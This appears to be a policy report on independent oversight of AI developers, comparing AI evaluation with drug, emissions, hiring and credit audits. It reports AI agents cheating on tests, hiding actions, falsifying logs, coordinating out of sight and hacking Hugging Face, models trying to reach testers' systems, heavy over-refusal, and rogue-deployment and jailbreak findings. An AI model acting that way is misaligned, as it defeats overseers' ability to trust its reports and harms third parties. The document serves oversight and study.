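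The Commission has spoken as though it has the authority. In September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But recalling a finished model would not undo a break-in during testing, and a developer could comply while continuing to test its next model.

In the United States, developers have published frameworks and reports under SB 53, but no penalty under the law had become public by early December. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack cites SB 53. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A lawsuit can force a company to produce internal emails and test records that SB 53 does not require it to publish, but only after something has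 gone wrong. The RAISE Act and the two auditor laws have no track record yet.

### Antidepressant trials

Drug regulators have been compelling companies to share data for much longer. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must submit its trial results, good and bad, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose staff analyse the data themselves. Doctors, by contrast, mostly read what the company chooses to publish in journals.

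Erick Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's evidence on 12 antidepressants with the evidence published in journals. The FDA had 74 trials and judged 38 (51%) positive. Companies had published 37 of those 38. Of the 36 trials the FDA judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published in a journal, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published in a way that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor reading the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) looked positive.

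The published trials also gave doctors an estimate of the drugs' benefit that was 32% too high on average. Each drug still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all the FDA's data.

The comparison was possible because the FDA knew which trials existed before anyone knew the results, and knew what each trial had set out to measure. It could therefore tell when a trial was missing or when a published article promoted a different result. AI regulators lack this information. The AI Office can ask for a developer's test results, but no law requires the developer to register a test before running it. So an overseer with the EU's powers should request a list of every test the developer ran on the model, with dates and versions, before choosing which results to see.

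The study also shows a limit of giving evidence only to a regulator. The FDA knew about the failed trials for years while doctors prescribed drugs based on the favorable part of the evidence. Turner and colleagues had to assemble the agency's reviews themselves, partly through freedom of information requests. Because the Commission's questions and answers are unpublished, buyers of AI systems could be in the same position as those doctors.

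Publication later improved. In 2022 Turner and colleagues found that companies had openly reported about half of the negative trials of four newer antidepressants. In the meantime, a 2007 law had required companies to register most trials publicly and post the results. Journals had also tightened their own rules, so the law may not explain all of the improvement.

### Driverless cars

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving their driverless cars. It publishes the reports, so outsiders can check part of what Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, says about its own safety. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers across more than 270 million miles, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

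Anyone can compare Waymo's crash count with the compulsory reports. The estimate for human drivers is more open to argument, because people don't report every minor crash and they drive on different roads from Waymo's cars. If human drivers had half as many injury crashes as Waymo assumed, the reduction would be 64% instead of 82%. That would still be a large improvement, so an outsider can reasonably accept the broad claim even if they doubt the exact figure.

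California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways anyway on November 11, 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It paused its driverless freeway rides across the country but kept its cars running on city streets.

The restriction is consistent with the 82% figure, which is an average over all roads and excludes incidents without a collision. California had the power to act on other evidence and to stop the use that worried it without shutting down the whole service.

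AI laws could easily miss near misses. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the definition mostly covers events that cause death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke this. If an agent accessed another company's computers by mistake and hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report it. An overseer who relies on compulsory reports should check which near misses the developer is allowed to leave out.

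Companies can also file false reports, though a reporting rule can make doing so an offence. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to the federal regulator. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and in 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

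### Objections and replies

Developers object that compulsory disclosure can expose trade secrets. The Commission must keep confidential information secret, and SB 53 lets companies redact it from published documents. Drug companies give their most valuable data to the FDA and remain profitable. Theft is a greater danger in AI, but a regulator seldom needs to know a developer's methods. To find out whether a developer hid a failed test, the regulator needs the test's date, the model version and the result.

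Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. The main duties in SB 53 apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, which already write most of these documents for their own use. Audits could be a bigger burden for smaller firms, particularly if nobody knows what a good audit looks like. According to Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" for this reason and warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to questionable audits and distrust. Rob Ellerveld, who runs the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied that businesses couldn't function without audited accounts.

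On judgements about dangerous models, Bennett has the stronger argument, because accountants work from detailed shared rules that AI auditors lack. California's timetable partly addresses her concern, since work on standards starts a year before the registry is due. Auditors can check plain facts, such as whether a company followed its own written policy, without waiting for those standards.

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both California laws because they would add a separate state system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua. OpenAI supported both laws. Congress is deadlocked over national rules, so for now the alternative to several state laws is no American law. The laws also conflict less than the alliance implied. OpenAI covers California and the EU with one framework, and New York copied much of SB 53. The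 deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a company can meet all of them by meeting the shortest.

When regulators overlap, one can also catch what another misses. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned from another government agency that a Cruise car had dragged the pedestrian.

The shortage of staff is harder to answer. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). METR has six people inside Anthropic alone. At that rate, the EU unit could cover six companies if its staff did nothing else. An open letter to EU leaders (summarised by Uuk) points out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

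The AI Office has some ways to do more with the staff it has. It has opened channels for complaints and whistleblower reports, which can help it decide what to investigate, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. A believable threat of inspection may also make developers more careful, even if the Commission inspects only a few. But developers will take that threat seriously only if the Commission can assemble a team, gain access and test a model before it is replaced, which the Commission has not yet tried to do.

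## Repeating the tests with an independent team

An overseer who doubts a test result can ask another team to repeat the test. This shows whether the developer ran it properly and reported it accurately. But if the pharmacists' 30,000 questions were too easy, a second team asking the same 30,000 would find nothing either. The second team is most useful if it can write its own questions, including misspelt ones, and put them to the assistant that customers use.

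### Volkswagen

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars in California, two Volkswagens and a BMW. The group expected the cars to be clean and hoped to cite them as an example to European regulators. In a state laboratory, both Volkswagens met the American limit for nitrogen oxides. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times.

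Volkswagen had written software that recognised the official test and kept the emission controls fully on only while the test lasted, so the cars would have passed any number of repeat laboratory tests. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so Volkswagen could not easily blame the measuring equipment or the route.

AI models can learn to recognise a test without anyone programming them to. An outside team should therefore include tasks that look like ordinary work, and should run a second model on the same tasks for comparison.

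The engineers published their results in May 2014 without accusing Volkswagen of cheating. When regulators asked about the results, the company blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but California tested them again and emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators had made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The outside test exposed the discrepancy, but getting an explanation required a regulator with the power to refuse approval. It also took 16 months, during which an AI developer may replace its best model several times.

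### What makes a team independent

A team that works for another organisation isn't independent in practice if the developer makes all the important decisions about its work. (Who pays also matters, as "Audits the vendor pays for, and who should choose the auditor" explains.)

| Decision | Independent arrangement | Sign of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who is on the team | The outside organisation picks its own people | The developer supplies members or can reject them |
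| What the team tests | The team can add targets as it learns more | The developer wrote the list of questions |
| Which model version | The version users will get, and one without safeguards | An early version, or no access to the model that matters |
| Time and computing budget | Enough to follow up on the first results | A window of a few days, or usage limits that slow the work |
| When the work stops | The team decides it has stopped learning anything important | The release date or the developer ends it |

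Some of these signs have innocent explanations. For instance, OpenAI can reject members of Transluce's team, but a company has good reason to screen people who will see its secrets. An overseer can ask whether the developer rejected anyone and why.

It is easier to check which version of the model was tested. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic ran its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. If an outside team had only an early version, the overseer should ask what changed afterwards and have the team repeat at least its most worrying tests.

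Time and computing limits can determine whether a team finds anything. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of a security startup's tests, a single attack has a 2.9% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse. If attempts were independent, a team would have a 75% chance of finding nothing after ten attempts and a 5% chance after 100. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures and repeat themselves, but a report that a team "could not break" a model means little unless it gives the number of attempts.

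METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR's staff contributed to the standard. An overseer can ask an evaluator whether its agreement with the developer meets AEF-1 and, if not, where it falls short.

### What the UK institute found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) designs its own tests and has run the same ones on models from competing companies. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system while obeying rules about what they could attack. AISI counted a model as cheating if it broke those rules or took a shortcut outside the scope of the task.

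All five models cheated in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 475 runs. If the other models had about as many runs, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI used an AI monitor to find the cheating and treats the rates as minimums, because the monitor may have missed some.

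When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. An overseer should therefore be wary of a safety case that relies on asking the model whether it misbehaved, or on reading its reasoning alone.

AISI had also set up one task incorrectly, so it was impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in separate tests, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took other unauthorised actions, such as trying to trick a person into running malicious code.

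These results come from AISI's tests, not the companies' own, so they don't show that the developers hid anything. But a buyer who read only a model's scores on hacking tests would not learn how often it breaks the rules to get them. AISI reviews transcripts by hand so that cheating doesn't inflate its published scores, and it warns that faster releases could leave outside evaluators too little time for that review. Cheating had already badly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast reports that METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before.

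### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that they would not interfere with the tests.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more willing to help with misuse than o3, OpenAI's specialised reasoning model, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025) reports that Claude models followed their developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, less well than o3 and o4-mini. Claude models also refused to answer up to 70% of the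 time on questions meant to catch invented facts, which made them less likely to state something false but also less useful.

A competitor has the skill to run difficult tests and little reason to make the model look good. But it may want to make the model look worse than its own, or test it leniently in the hope that the other developer will do the same. Publishing both sets of results on the same day, as the companies did, helps a little because each can respond to the other's methods.

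The exercise also showed how testers' unfamiliarity with a model can distort a result. For one test, OpenAI replayed conversations in which people had found weaknesses in its own models. Claude did well, but OpenAI noted that this was expected because nobody had adapted the attacks to Claude. In another test, Claude looked worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. An outside team could avoid both problems by adapting its attacks to the model, checking a sample of grades by hand, and letting the developer comment on the results, but not change them, before publication.

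OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings broadly matched the research priorities OpenAI already had. If so, the findings were mainly useful to people outside OpenAI. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results appeared on August 27, so the results were already partly out of date.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI asked METR to investigate what the agents had done. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI under control, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, though OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing.

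METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this number with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. OpenAI had disclosed the message board three weeks earlier, but METR's investigation also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked.

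METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automatic grader, not to steal answers to the exercises, as early accounts had claimed. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any exercise, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. A company that thought its agents wanted answers might try to prevent another attack by guarding the answers more closely, which would not have stopped agents that could already produce them.

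METR also checked whether it had the right evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. That sample was too small to include all 700 attackers and was likely to miss agents that had used the message board without attacking anyone. METR raised the problem, and OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

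Other overseers could use the same check. For example, an overseer could pick 100 customer complaints at random and look for the conversation behind each one to find out whether the pharmacy's developer had handed over all its conversation records.

The computing budget also mattered. OpenAI raised METR's limit from 40 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute to 400 million. If an average transcript had five million tokens, reading all 1,300 or so once would have taken almost three hours at the first limit and about 16 minutes at the last.

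Three people could not read that much, so METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the analysis. Sol had also taken part in the incident, although Greenblatt (2026) puts its share of the activity at roughly 5%. METR found that its analysis agents made mistakes and showed poor judgement, and it could check only some of their work. Another company's model might have made different mistakes, so an overseer should ask to use one where the developer's security rules allow it.

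The records were not fully reliable, because agents had deliberately falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones.

### How independent the investigation was

METR's investigation does poorly on several of the criteria above. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed to the seven questions. It had asked for one of them, about whether the exercises had contributed to the misbehaviour. That was a reasonable question, because many of the agents had been attempting exercises that turned out to be impossible. But the answer could also shift some blame from OpenAI's models to the people who wrote the exercises.

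METR had published an outline for such investigations the day before it reached the agreement. OpenAI's terms left out three of the outline's questions: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Evaluators should publish outlines like this before they negotiate, so that readers can see what the developer would not let the evaluators study.

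The model behind most of the attack was also unavailable. OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers could not use it either. METR could read what the agents had done but could not change the circumstances to see whether they would do it again.

Some readers did not consider the result independent. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter objected that OpenAI could redact the report and that METR depended on the company's goodwill for future access. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

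The criticism of the terms is fair, but it's hard to read METR's findings as a favour to OpenAI. They are good evidence about what the agents did that week, but not about why OpenAI failed to stop them, because METR had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response.

On those subjects, the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found some damaging admissions in the company's own report, including that it learned of the break-in about a week after it happened. She also noted that the report left out the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not there to confirm it.

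METR wants companies to log incidents like the Hugging Face one systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would do that work or at least review it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### One yardstick for every developer

A buyer choosing between two models can't compare their developers' results if each developer used a different test. Gray Swan launched its tracker on December 1, 2026, to put models from many companies through the same 17 sets of tests. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

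One set of tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate among 20 models, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. A buyer who knew only that Google made a model would know little about how often it cheats. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

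The result also gives some outside support to OpenAI's claim, based partly on its own test, that it had greatly reduced this kind of behaviour in GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan tested Astra's successor on tasks that OpenAI had not written, and that model rarely cheated on them either.

These rates are averages over 25 scenarios, so they can hide a serious weakness. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as Fable 5.2. An overseer should ask Gray Swan for the results from the scenarios closest to its own use. The pharmacy, for example, would care much more about an assistant that reports a drug check it never ran than about one that deletes files.

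Developers will also optimize for any single test used as the standard. They can improve their scores by training on similar tasks even if they never see the private ones, so Gray Swan will have to keep writing new scenarios. Gray Swan credits Meta on the cheating test, so anyone comparing Meta's models with others should ask what Meta contributed.

### An account of risk from outside

When an independent team repeats a developer's tests, the developer still decides which dangers to consider. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR independently assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, by contrast, examined arguments that Anthropic had written.

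METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would stop them). It used its own tests of the companies' models, private information about how each company used and monitored AI, and published research. METR has also stress-tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents.

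METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected the risk to grow within months. In the break-in at Hugging Face that July, agents organised for days without OpenAI's knowledge, although this was not quite what METR had described because OpenAI had started the agents itself. METR's warning therefore looks reasonable in hindsight.

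The assessment covered whole companies and did not depend on a release date. The four companies could not veto the report, but they could remove their private information from it. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

Each company could also leave without anyone being told. All four named companies stayed to the end, but readers can't know whether a fifth started and left after seeing its results. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. METR disclosed all of this, but the report will be little help to an overseer who wants to know which of the four companies is safest.

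### When outsiders find nothing

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only show that the attacker was not good enough. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break AI models for prizes. According to figures it published in December 2026, participants succeeded more than 157,000 times, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at all. An overseer who picked one participant at random would have had a 74% chance of getting someone who never succeeded. If the overseer had picked five, the chance that all of them had failed would have been 22%.

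Many of those participants were probably amateurs who tried briefly, and a professional team should do better. An overseer can find out how much better by asking what the team found in similar systems. The team's failure to break the pharmacy's assistant is fairly reassuring if it broke four of the last five assistants it tested, but means very little if it has never broken one.

Nobody can work out how often outside teams find something that developers missed, because many of the teams' findings stay private. METR wrote a separate private report for each of the four companies in its early 2026 assessment. Its private report to OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. Private reporting lets a developer fix a weakness before an attacker hears of it, and may make the developer more willing to invite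 testers back. But it also prevents an overseer from knowing whether outside testers found nothing or found a great deal and could not publish it. The overseer should ask each testing team how many tests it has run for the developer, and how many of the results the developer let it publish.

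## Audits the vendor pays for, and who should choose the auditor

Anthropic chose METR to review its risk reports, and OpenAI chose the four organisations it gave access to. In many other industries, the company being audited also pays the auditor. The longest public record of that arrangement in AI comes from New York City, where employers must get audits of software that ranks job applicants.

### Hiring audits in New York

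New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on July 5, 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless someone has audited it for bias within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

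The employer either hires the auditor or relies on an audit that the software's vendor commissioned. The city's rules disqualify an auditor who helped build or use the software, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a financial interest in either. The audit fee doesn't count as a financial interest.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. Suppose a tool recommends 300 of 1,000 men for an interview and 180 of 800 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one, so the impact ratio for women is 0.225 / 0.3 = 0.75. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

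Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under other laws.

The audit leaves out age and disability. It also doesn't test whether the tool picks good workers, and a tool that chose candidates by tossing a coin would get ratios close to 1.

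Combining data from several employers can also hide a problem at one of them. Say a tool recommends half of the 1,000 men and half of the 1,000 women who apply to a large employer. At a smaller one, it recommends 100 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.5. The combined rates are 50% for men and 45.8% for women, a ratio of 0.92. An employer that receives a vendor's audit should ask for the figures for its own applicants.

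### How few employers published audits

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 that had posted an audit. Nearly all the audits showed ratios above 0.8.

Neither figure measures how many employers broke the law or how biased the tools were. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that employers decide for themselves whether their tools fit this definition. An employer with a bad audit result could decide that a manager's opinion counts for slightly more than the software, and then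 not publish the audit. The high ratios in the published audits may partly reflect such choices.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review that called New York City's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144 "ineffective". The city department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, some concerned the auditor's independence. Others concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, or how companies had posted them.

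The city relied mainly on complaints to catch companies that, unlike those 32, had published nothing. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of those calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Job applicants are also unlikely to know that an employer used a tool if the employer didn't tell them.

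The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including one to consult the city's technology office when it reviews audits. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, which would be a serious threat to many employers if they expected the city to impose them.

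An overseer can learn from two gaps in New York's rules on hiring software. The city required an independent auditor, a public result and a penalty, but it let employers decide whether they needed an audit, and almost nobody repeated the auditors' work.

### An audit that a vendor commissioned

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants, including through video interviews. It hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, a firm run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit one of its products. In January 2021 HireVue said the audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias.

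Alex Engler, a researcher at Brookings, read the report and objected in *Fast Company* that it did not support such a broad conclusion. The audit covered one use of the software, a ready-made assessment for early-career applicants. It did not examine the most criticized features, such as the analysis of applicants' faces, which HireVue said it had stopped using.

The audit may have been sound. The dispute was about how it was described by the client, who had paid for it and controlled the announcement. An auditor can reduce the risk of such a dispute by writing a one-paragraph summary, with the scope in the first sentence, and making the client agree to publish no other description. A buyer should ask for the engagement letter, the contract that sets out what the auditor agreed to examine, and compare it with the product on offer. DLA Piper similarly advises employers in New York not to assume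 that a vendor's audit satisfies the law.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix these incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the regulator. The system already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

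Hardly anyone trusted the reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors would supply a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), so they presumably skipped at least some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

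The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
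- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old rules to measure false reporting. At these plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the plant met the pollution standard. Many of the false readings were just within the limit, probably because much lower ones would have looked suspicious. Under the new rules, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

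About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move an average plant to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They risked the harshest penalties, such as losing their electricity, which the regulator reserved for readings far above the limit.

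Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most because every treated plant got all of it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings. Spot checks would achieve less if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers. Randomly assigning auditors would not help if the fee were too low to cover the measurements. They also have non-experimental evidence that the second-year bonuses made reports more accurate.

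Higher pay alone probably wasn't enough to make auditors report honestly. An auditor who started doing the work properly spent an estimated 26,000 rupees more per plant and received only about 21,000 more. An auditor who expected no checks would have made more money by keeping the higher fee and inventing the readings.

Overseers who adopt only one part of the package should therefore expect less than an 80% improvement. New York could adopt all of it fairly easily. An impact ratio is simple arithmetic, so a second auditor with the same records should get the same answer, and the city could assign auditors and pay them from a fund that employers contribute to.

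For frontier AI, spot checks would work for plain facts, such as whether a monitor was on. But if two teams disagree about whether a model has dangerous aims, nobody can tell which to pay the bonus. Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while very few organisations can assess a frontier model. The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because their regulator punished them severely, and a developer that faces no consequences has less reason to respond to an accurate report.

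### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have had decades to develop reputations for accuracy. Their history shows how far reputation can protect an auditor's judgement when the client pays.

Investors used to pay for bond ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared how the two agencies rated the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

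Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from later decades. Researchers compared the credit ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. At another agency, the team that monitored ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades.

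Before the financial crisis of 2008, issuers of mortgage securities could shop among agencies for a good rating. An AI developer that shops for an auditor can get a misleading result even if every auditor is honest. If three auditors each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system, and their mistakes are unrelated, there is a 49% chance that at least one will pass it. Publishing only the favorable opinion is as misleading as reporting only the best of several tests. An overseer should ask how many auditors the developer approached and whether any of them gave a preliminary opinion.

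US reforms of auditing and credit ratings were smaller than Gujarat's. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to require payment up front, so issuers could no longer see a rating before paying for it. Federal laws of 2002 and 2010 limited what other services auditors and rating agencies could sell to the companies they assessed. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to new securities, but the final law replaced this with a study. The regulator never introduced the system, so issuers still choose and pay for most ratings.

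### Conditions for evaluators of frontier AI

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on September 18, 2026, after several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for at least the following:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company may own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
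- Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for specified reasons and for a limited time.
- The company may not retaliate over an unflattering finding, and evaluators have funding that will continue if they publish one.
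- Access matches that of senior employees who do similar risk assessments, and includes private conversations with staff.

Neither company's arrangements fully meet these conditions. For example, Apollo Research can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved. The condition on funding is probably the hardest to meet, because nobody has built a system that would pay an evaluator that had angered a developer.

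The letter cites AEF-1, the group's longer standard for outside evaluations, as an example of detailed terms. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares AEF-1 with conflict-of-interest rules in medicine and science and finds several gaps. One question in AEF-1 is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or its direct competitors. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who is considering a job offer from it, could answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous four years.

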